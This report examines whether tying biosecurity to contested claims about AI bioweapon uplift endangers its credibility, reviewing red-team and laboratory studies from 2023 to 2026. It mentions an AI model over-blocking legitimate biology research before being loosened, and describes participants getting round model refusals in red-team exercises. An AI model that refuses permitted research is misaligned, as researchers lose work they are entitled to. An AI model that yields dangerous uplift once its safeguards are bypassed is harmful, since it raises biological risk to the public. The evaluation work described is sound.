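# Does tying biosecurity to disputed claims about AI put its credibility at risk?

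## What is the case for biosecurity, and how did AI become part of it?

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and limit disease outbreaks. This report deals mainly with outbreaks that people cause, through deliberate misuse or by accident. Biosecurity includes disease surveillance, vaccine stockpiles, oversight of risky experiments and checks on who buys custom-made DNA. Since 2023, many people in the field have warned that AI chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested that warning repeatedly, with conflicting results. If the warning came to look exaggerated, the rest of biosecurity might lose credibility too, even though most of the case for it is much older than chatbots.

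### The case without AI

Natural pandemics are the clearest part of the case for biosecurity. By March 2020, COVID-19 had reached nearly every country. Governments had ample warning, as researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point out, but were still unprepared.

States and their laboratories are another source of danger. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, a weapons programme disguised as a pharmaceutical company. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 68 people, according to *my best 11,600-word guess* (2026), a history of such weapons posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Imperial Japan's Unit 731 had earlier killed tens of thousands of Chinese civilians with biological weapons.

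Terrorists have managed far less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which writers on the subject often bring up, killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. Its members had tried a biological weapon first, spraying anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but harmed no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the main suspect, whose guilt some still dispute, was a US Army researcher with years of experience in the field.

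In 2017 an American company, Tonix, announced that a Canadian scientist had built horsepox virus from pieces of DNA. NPR (2018) reported that the team had ordered the pieces from a commercial firm for about $100,000 and had infectious virus by the summer of 2016. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which survives only in guarded stocks. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) described the work as crossing a Rubicon. But DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, argued that anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox this way would still need special tools, time and *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people gain by practice and can hardly convey in writing. Even so, they wanted more "partial solutions" in place. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, called for stronger oversight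 of any research that raises the risk of a pandemic. All of this took place at least four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

One such partial solution is *gene synthesis screening*. Makers of custom DNA check who the customer is and what they have ordered, usually by comparing the order against a list of dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists in New York State made poliovirus from synthetic material and private firms took the first steps to prevent misuse.

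The weak point in the case for biosecurity is that bioterrorist attacks have rarely killed anyone. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. Germs are slow and hard to aim, and a bomb or a gun is cheaper. The case therefore has to rest on scale rather than frequency, since a contagious pathogen could kill millions even if an attack is unlikely, and on the fact that many of the same defences work against natural outbreaks and accidents. American politicians had accepted this case well before chatbots came along. The White House published a National Biodefense Strategy in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) notes that leaders of both parties had by then invested in biosecurity for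 two decades.

### How AI entered in 2023

The rarity of attacks also made AI look important. Few people have both a wish to kill strangers and training in biology, and AI could supply some of the missing expertise, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) gives an example. One suggested reason for Aum's failures with biology is that its lead scientist, a virologist with a PhD, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. An AI tutor might have corrected that misunderstanding.

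This kind of help is called *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *Novice uplift* is uplift for people with little laboratory training, and *expert uplift* is uplift for people with advanced training. Even if a chatbot's answers look alarming, it gives no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would have found just as easily.

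In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to the White House. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) appears to describe the same box. It reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), got the instructions from ChatGPT and filled the tubes, and that a colleague took the box to the meeting. The demonstration showed that a chatbot would name the right materials and that a person could obtain them. But the person asking was an expert, nobody assembled the ingredients, and the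 demonstration didn't measure what the same expert could have done with a search engine.

Esvelt was also the senior author of the year's best-known paper on the subject, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). It describes a class exercise held at MIT in or shortly before June 2023. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, explained in outline how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to gaps in the screening of DNA orders. They also suggested that anyone without the skills hire a contract laboratory. The paper concludes that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

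That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small exercise. There was no comparison group, and the students could use search engines on their own devices throughout, so nobody can tell what the chatbots added. No one did laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses would work, and less to any limit of the chatbots.

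Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the matter at a Senate hearing in July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study, conducted with biosecurity experts, of whether AI systems could supply the specialist knowledge that would-be attackers cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He wrote that the systems of the day could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. Amodei gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, so outside readers of the testimony could not check what the study had measured. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological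 attack* reported in its second sentence that, according to Amodei, AI could help unskilled attackers develop biological weapons, but that sentence did not mention the two-to-three-year timeframe.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a more guarded account in October. For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts and held a workshop, but did not seek a consensus. Nearly all of the experts thought that a malicious person could get harmful information from a chatbot, but they disagreed about how much it would help. Some thought it added very little to a web search, and many laboratory scientists expected that money, equipment and expertise would still be hurdles for an attacker. These were informed opinions that Carter and colleagues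 did not test. Their recommendations included safeguards for AI models, but also legally required DNA screening and much more spending on pandemic preparedness.

These four pieces of evidence come from overlapping groups of people. Esvelt worked on both the box and the classroom exercise. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours probing its chatbot, so Amodei and Casagrande were probably drawing on much the same work. A Gryphon scientist also reviewed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report before publication.

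In December, Casagrande (2023) gave a Senate forum the fullest public description of Gryphon's tests, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His team had asked the models several dozen questions covering every stage of weapon-making, each at least ten times. The models made frequent mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected the errors to become rarer. This is the best evidence of a trend from that year, but the tests measured only the accuracy of answers. Casagrande conceded that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much chatbots help a malicious actor. Researchers at RAND and OpenAI tried to measure this in 2024.

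By then the claim had reached the top of the US government. In early November, two days after the White House issued an executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". The claim already had doubters, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. She told Semafor that AI could not replicate the hands-on knowledge gained by working in a laboratory.

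### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argued about AI and biological weapons in 2023 were often arguing about different things. At least three claims were in play:

1. Catastrophic biological risk justifies action.
2. AI will raise that risk materially.
3. Today's chatbots already do.

Institute for Progress' *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023) uses "catastrophic" for sudden disasters that governments and companies together could not control, well beyond the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people, by the count that Soice and colleagues use.

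Most of the specialists who raised the alarm were making the forecast (claim 2) and were cautious about present risk. Amodei described his findings as the first signs of risk. In slides on its tests, Gryphon Scientific said that current models could give "limited aid" to most malicious actors. A year later, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, still described the help from AI tools as marginal, though it worried about what was coming. But people can easily take a box of test tubes in the White House, or a news story that leaves out the dates, as proof that chatbots are dangerous now.

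The distinction matters when results come in. If researchers gave one group of novices a chatbot and another group only the internet, and the two groups did about equally well at laboratory tasks, the study would have a *null result*, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference. A null result does not show that there is no difference, because a small study can easily miss a real one, but a large and careful null result would count heavily against the claim that today's chatbots help novices. A government that had good reason to want DNA orders screened before the trial would still have the same reason afterwards. The Canadian team made its horsepox virus in 2016 with training, patience and a commercial DNA supplier, and someone with the same training and worse intentions could attempt something similar with a more dangerous virus without a chatbot. CSET, a research centre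 at Georgetown University, says in its assessment of AI and biological risk that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI.

The forecast would also survive, but it would be weaker. A trial tests only one year's models, so believers can always say that next year's will be better. That reply is reasonable once or twice, but less so if the forecast dates keep getting pushed back.

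Claim 1 does not depend on either claim about AI. If anything, they depend on it, because a rise in biological risk is worth worrying about only if the risk was already serious. But people do not learn arguments in logical order. A Senate aide, for example, might never have thought about pandemics caused by people until the hearing of July 2023, and might have come away believing that chatbots could teach terrorists to make a virus. If the aide later reads that they cannot, the aide loses their only reason for caring about biosecurity, and it would not be foolish to drop the whole subject. The aide may also trust the messengers less the next time they give a warning, and could find a motive for exaggeration in Olvera's account, in which the incentives of advocacy and policy organisations push them towards worst-case scenarios. *Spillover* is a loss of trust in biosecurity as a whole because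 of doubt about one of its claims. The aide is hypothetical, and only evidence can show how often real listeners react this way.

### Tied in argument, tied in law

Biosecurity can depend on AI in two ways. In the first, advocates give AI as the reason to act. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, based his 2018 case for stronger oversight on horsepox. In later testimony, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, he warned that people could misuse AI models "now or in the foreseeable future" to create new pandemic threats, which covers both a present danger and a predicted one. He also co-wrote Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, which urged governments to move faster on testing AI models. A new danger is a fair reason to raise an old subject, and it gets attention that the old reasons may no longer get. But part of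 the case now depends on whether listeners believe the claim about AI.

The other tie is legal, and it forms when officials write a biosecurity measure into AI policy. Gene synthesis screening is the clearest case. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed that the government make research funding conditional on using suppliers that met them. Companies screened voluntarily, and the guidance the government issued in 2010 was also voluntary. Epstein and colleagues recount that a funding requirement came in October 2023, as part of President Biden's executive order on AI. The same order called for a study of AI and biosecurity, which led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

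An argument for biosecurity that relies on a claim about AI fails when people stop believing the claim. But a biosecurity rule that is legally part of an AI policy can be lost even while everyone still believes the claim, because a new government may scrap the policy for reasons that have nothing to do with biology. The advisory board had proposed much the same screening requirement 17 years before President Biden's AI order, without chatbots in mind. The requirement has been in doubt since President Trump rescinded that order.

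## What did the 2024 studies find, and what could they not show?

In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute that often advises the US government, and OpenAI each published the kind of comparison that the evidence of 2023 had lacked. Each gave some people a chatbot as well as the internet and others the internet alone, and had experts score the results. Neither found a statistically significant difference. This weakened the claim that the chatbots of the day were dangerous, but by less than RAND's own publicity suggested.

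### Did chatbots improve attack plans?

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker. The 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used twelve of the teams, each meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone familiar with chatbots. Their members were therefore not novices, although some knew little about past biological attacks.

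Each team had to write a plan for a biological attack on behalf of one of four invented groups, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, model A for one and model B for the other. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random and did not name the models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on the work. They could not use printed material, the dark web or non-English sources.

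Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work and the security experts whether the operation would. After the first round, the judges met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores into a "viability" score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets 2.2 rather than the ordinary average of 3, since an attack needs both.

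On average, the teams with a chatbot did slightly worse than the teams without one:

| Access | Teams | Average viability (1 to 9) | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the chatbots made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a result significant. The teams with model A came closest to showing a benefit in their operational scores, where they were 0.88 points ahead, but the gap was not significant (p = 0.14). On biology, the main concern, the same teams were half a point behind.

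The chat logs and interviews help explain this. Model A refused many detailed questions, and several of its teams went back to Google. One said the model "just saves time". Model B answered more freely, but in small pieces that people had to check. One team said it had got the information it needed from model B, but it came last of the twelve.

There were only twelve teams, and their scores varied widely. The team with model A scored 1.23 points better than the internet-only team in one scenario and 1.20 points worse in another. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. With only four teams in the comparison group, one low score can pull down the average, which in this case would make the chatbots look more helpful.

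The study therefore had little *statistical power*, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. By the usual 95% standard, their scores are compatible with a true effect from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. A large benefit from these models looks unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

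Another difficulty is that none of the plans, with or without a chatbot, reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the participants may have represented real attackers poorly, that the exercise's design may have limited them, or that planning such an attack is very hard. They concede that either of the first two could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. To support the third, they cite a database of more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of those attacks involved biological weapons, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero.

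The three remaining teams, all of which had chatbots, were outside the main comparison. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest scores. These teams were the closest the study came to testing novices, but no similar team worked without a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots helped them. The third team was good at getting round the models' safeguards and had the highest score, 5.24. According to the logs, however, its biology score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, and its skill with chatbots made no difference. The team also finished late and skipped the judges' meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same deduction would have put it behind the best of the ordinary teams.

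### How RAND described the result

RAND had already published a preliminary report on the exercise in October 2023. Its newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) opened by suggesting that AI might help attacks succeed where earlier ones had failed for lack of knowledge. It said that chatbots could produce "concerning outputs" that might help someone plan an attack, but that nobody yet knew whether these outputs went beyond what was already online.

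RAND's January newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), had a very different tone. It said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", which suggested that they "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a terrorist group or individual. It also said that research should continue as the technology improved.

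The full report contains the weaker claim that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk". RAND's study could detect only differences of about one point or more on a nine-point scale, so the models could have changed the risk by a smaller amount without the study detecting it.

RAND also went too far in the study itself. Mouton and colleagues write that planning a biological attack lies beyond the ability of the models of summer 2023. They say they cannot tell how far it lies beyond that ability, "only that it does". Scores from twelve teams can't establish that. The chat logs give the claim some further support, since the researchers found no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet, but this depends on their judgement of what counts as meaningful. The claim also seems at odds with a later passage, which says that the results "do not and could not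 disprove the existence of risk".

The tone changed between October and January because of further analysis, not because of new and safer chatbots. Two of the worrying exchanges in the October newsletter, one about obtaining a dangerous pathogen and one about a cover story for buying another, seem to be the same ones that the January report reproduces. By January, Mouton and colleagues had scored the plans and compared such answers with public health websites and scientific journals. They judged the answers no more harmful than what anyone could find in those sources. Someone who read only the two newsletters would have been told in October that AI might help terrorists plan an attack, and in January that it could not. This is a good argument for waiting for the comparison before publishing a study's alarming findings.

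### Did chatbots help people find dangerous information?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study with a narrower task. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 100 participants worked alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use its GPT-4 model and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

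Participants had up to five hours to answer five research questions, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each question concerned a different agent, so that nobody would get a complete recipe. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. The gains in completeness were similar, 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI suspected this was partly because chatbots write at length and people don't always note down everything they find. GPT-4 did not make either group faster or more inventive. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said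 the gains were too small to be conclusive.

Critics soon objected to the statistics. With five questions, several measures and two groups, OpenAI had dozens of differences to test. If you run 50 tests at the usual threshold, two or three will look significant by luck alone. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that sets a stricter threshold for each test, and none of the differences passed. But it acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction, and the difference would have been significant.

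The critics have a point, because the correction makes most sense when researchers search through many outcomes without a clear idea of what they expect, and this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the data could make a chance result look significant. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and so reach significance more easily. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat with finding information, which is how OpenAI itself interpreted the numbers. The study is not good evidence that chatbots gave no help.

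The students gained less than the experts, although the usual fear is about novices. However, the two groups used different chatbots. The experts had a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. It is therefore unclear whether the experts gained more because they asked better questions or because their model was more willing to answer. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. On two of the five questions, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. That is the most worrying detail in the study for anyone concerned about novice uplift, though with 25 people in each half of a group it could be chance.

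OpenAI's researchers also found, though they had not set out to measure it, that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism has nonetheless been rare, they inferred that the main obstacle for attackers was probably access to a laboratory or expertise in the relevant sciences. If they are right, a chatbot that only helps people find information helps attackers with the part that was already easiest. A government worried about attackers would then do better to monitor laboratories and suppliers of custom DNA, whatever it thinks of chatbots.

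### What neither study tested

Neither study was a *wet-lab study*, in which people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions or writing plans. In March, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that for this reason both organisations may have overstated their results. RAND tested whether people could write a plan, but concluded that chatbots did not increase the risk of an attack. OpenAI tested whether people could find information, but wrote about an uplift in "biological threat creation".

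RAND's overstatement makes chatbots sound safer than its exercise could show, because a model that is no use for planning might still help someone whose experiment keeps failing. OpenAI's makes GPT-4 sound more dangerous than its study could show, because a person with better notes may still fail in the laboratory. Neither study showed how much tacit knowledge a chatbot could replace. In July 2024, according to Pannu and colleagues, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how well a newer model, GPT-4o, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Active Site, a research organisation, later ran a laboratory trial with novices.

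Walsh also complained that OpenAI's marking scheme gave no credit for later steps to someone who missed an early one, so a person with one gap near the start could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. Another complaint was that nobody could repeat RAND's exercise with the same models, because RAND did not name them. He also noted that with many more participants, differences of the same size could have been statistically significant. This is true of both studies, but for RAND the significant result would have been that chatbots made attack plans worse.

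Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. If model A's teams did no better because the model kept refusing, the null result partly reflects how well its safeguards worked and is weaker evidence of what the model knew. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards, and thought such models might be less capable but could improve. The experts in OpenAI's study used an unrestricted model and gained more than the students, who used the ordinary one. Safeguards may have reduced the students' gains, but the experts' training explains the difference equally well.

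The two studies are less independent of each other than they look, because Gryphon Scientific worked on both. Gryphon, whose founder Rocco Casagrande had helped to raise the alarm in 2023, supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and two of its eight judges. It also wrote and marked OpenAI's test, and Casagrande co-wrote that study. Any mistake in Gryphon's idea of what an attacker needs to know could therefore have affected both results. But both results were null, which should count in Gryphon's favour, since people out to exaggerate the danger would hardly have helped to produce them. OpenAI was also testing its own product. As Walsh pointed out, a company that studies its own models will always look as if it has a conflict of interest, but outsiders like RAND often can't get access to unreleased or modified versions.

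The most important limit was that both studies tested models from 2023. RAND's were from that summer, and OpenAI used a June version of GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies, wrote that even if GPT-4 could not get an attacker over the threshold, that would not show whether GPT-5 could. He added that real attackers, unlike OpenAI's lone participants, could work in groups, take their time and learn from their mistakes. Later models have led to different conclusions. In December 2025 RAND itself published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title is nearly the reverse of the January 2024 newsletter.

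These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. The usual statistical rules guard against false alarms, because in most of science it is bad to announce an effect that isn't there. OpenAI argued that in tests of dangerous abilities a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, and that researchers should choose their methods accordingly. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but riskier as a rule for public statements. A field that announces a danger whenever its tests cannot exclude one will raise many false alarms, and people may stop listening to its other warnings too.

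### The high point of doubt

Scientific doubt about the AI claim was strongest in December 2024, when Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The 13 authors came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and two AI companies, Cohere and Mistral. They concluded that the research was young, often speculative and sometimes hard to check, and that the AI models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They wrote that popular concerns "are not supported by the available scientific evidence".

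For chatbots, the review relied on four studies: the classroom exercise at MIT, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. The MIT exercise had no comparison group. Anthropic's test found "minor uplift", but the company had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four studies. They cited in support the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an American government advisory body, which concluded in January 2024 that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk because they gave people nothing that was not already on the internet.

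The review also covered AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In theory, someone could use such tools to design a more dangerous pathogen. Peppin and colleagues thought this unlikely for the moment, because the tools still failed in unexpected ways at the tasks they were built for, and using them well took skills that few people have.

Their main argument concerned what an attacker must do after getting the information: obtain materials, make the agent, test it and release it. The review found no study of how a chatbot's help with reading carries over to those later steps. By one estimate it cites, only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That estimate comes partly from Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists who had raised the alarm. This is a good argument against assuming that a chatbot's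 fluent answer is enough to produce a weapon. But if nobody has measured whether chatbots help in the laboratory, the sceptics also lack evidence that they don't.

The review also makes the evidence sound more consistent than it was. According to the caption of its table of studies, all those with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's teams did slightly worse with chatbots, and the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Some of the review's authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which stood to gain from lighter rules on AI, just as Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from appearing to take the danger seriously. Still, the review's central judgement was fair on the evidence of 2024. Unless one counts the result in OpenAI's footnote, no public study had shown that a chatbot made anyone significantly better at any part of an attack than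 the internet did.

Peppin and colleagues asked for better studies, covering the whole chain from idea to attack, and for more attention to AI models built specifically for biology. In the final version of the paper, published in June 2025, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk, and called it a future risk and not an immediate threat. They also discussed newer models. OpenAI had said that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had said that its Claude 3.7 model was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests. Peppin and colleagues still wrote in the abstract that current models posed no immediate risk.

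## What have the studies of 2025 and 2026 found?

At the end of 2024, the public evidence gave little support to the idea that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. By the summer of 2025, an AI model had beaten most virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened their safeguards. But in a later trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, those with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than those without. The two findings are compatible, because the test measured whether a model could pick the right answers, while the trial measured whether beginners could get experiments to work.

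### Why the AI companies added safeguards

In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model scored 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94% of the experts, as a co-author of the laboratory trial wrote in an essay for METR, which tests AI models.

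The test's format is harsh, so the experts' score of 22% is less poor than it sounds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists between four and ten statements, and the person must identify all the true ones. Someone guessing at random on ten statements would be right about once in a thousand tries. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, which a virologist with a failed experiment would normally do. However, they could search the internet, and they still did worse than the model. That weakened the argument, common in 2024, that chatbots offered nothing a search engine didn't.

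In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision, because novices with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with its ChatGPT Agent. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model, but neither was still confident that a novice couldn't. Both acted on a principle OpenAI had defended in 2024, that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

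Anthropic's language has become firmer since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its November 2026 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. These are positive judgements rather than admissions of doubt, but much of the evidence behind them comes from written work. The tests Anthropic listed for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included no laboratory experiments, and the company acknowledged that laboratory skill was hard to quantify.

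Safeguards that stop an attacker can also stop a medical researcher. After too many false alarms, Anthropic changed its Claude Fable 5 model in August 2026 so that it blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. The model still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

The boldest version of the new view came from RAND, where Brent and McKelvey argued in December 2025 that models already available raised the risk of biological weapons, and that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. In their view, a language model can put into words what such a project needs to succeed. They then asked three models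 from 2024 how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

The bomb-maker's case is a good reason not to assume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop every determined amateur. But one success is little evidence of how many others would fail, and chemists, unlike biologists, don't have to keep their ingredients alive. The evidence about the models is also limited. A dialogue can show that a model's instructions are correct, but researchers had to put beginners in a laboratory to find out whether they could follow them.

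### Novices in the laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory first tested on a small scale whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no experience of such work. Over about three days, each had to get bacteria to produce a particular harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

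A gap at least this large in the model's favour would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference, so the apparently large benefit may be due to chance. The researchers also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices would manage alone. Their observations may be more useful than the scores. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model did not have this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed the work.

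Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how AI helps people and stop aiming for statistical significance. This is sensible with ten participants, but a government also needs to know how large the effect is.

The research non-profit Active Site ran a trial large enough to attempt to answer whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.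 Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The companies' filters for dangerous questions were switched off, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than in RAND's 2024 exercise, where one of the models refused to answer many detailed questions.

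Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial, because together they stand for the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one. Active Site's summary gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
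| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

On most other measures the chatbot group did slightly better. The difference in success at growing cells was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, with 80% of those with chatbots succeeding and 63% of those without. People with chatbots also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the chatbot group completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA.

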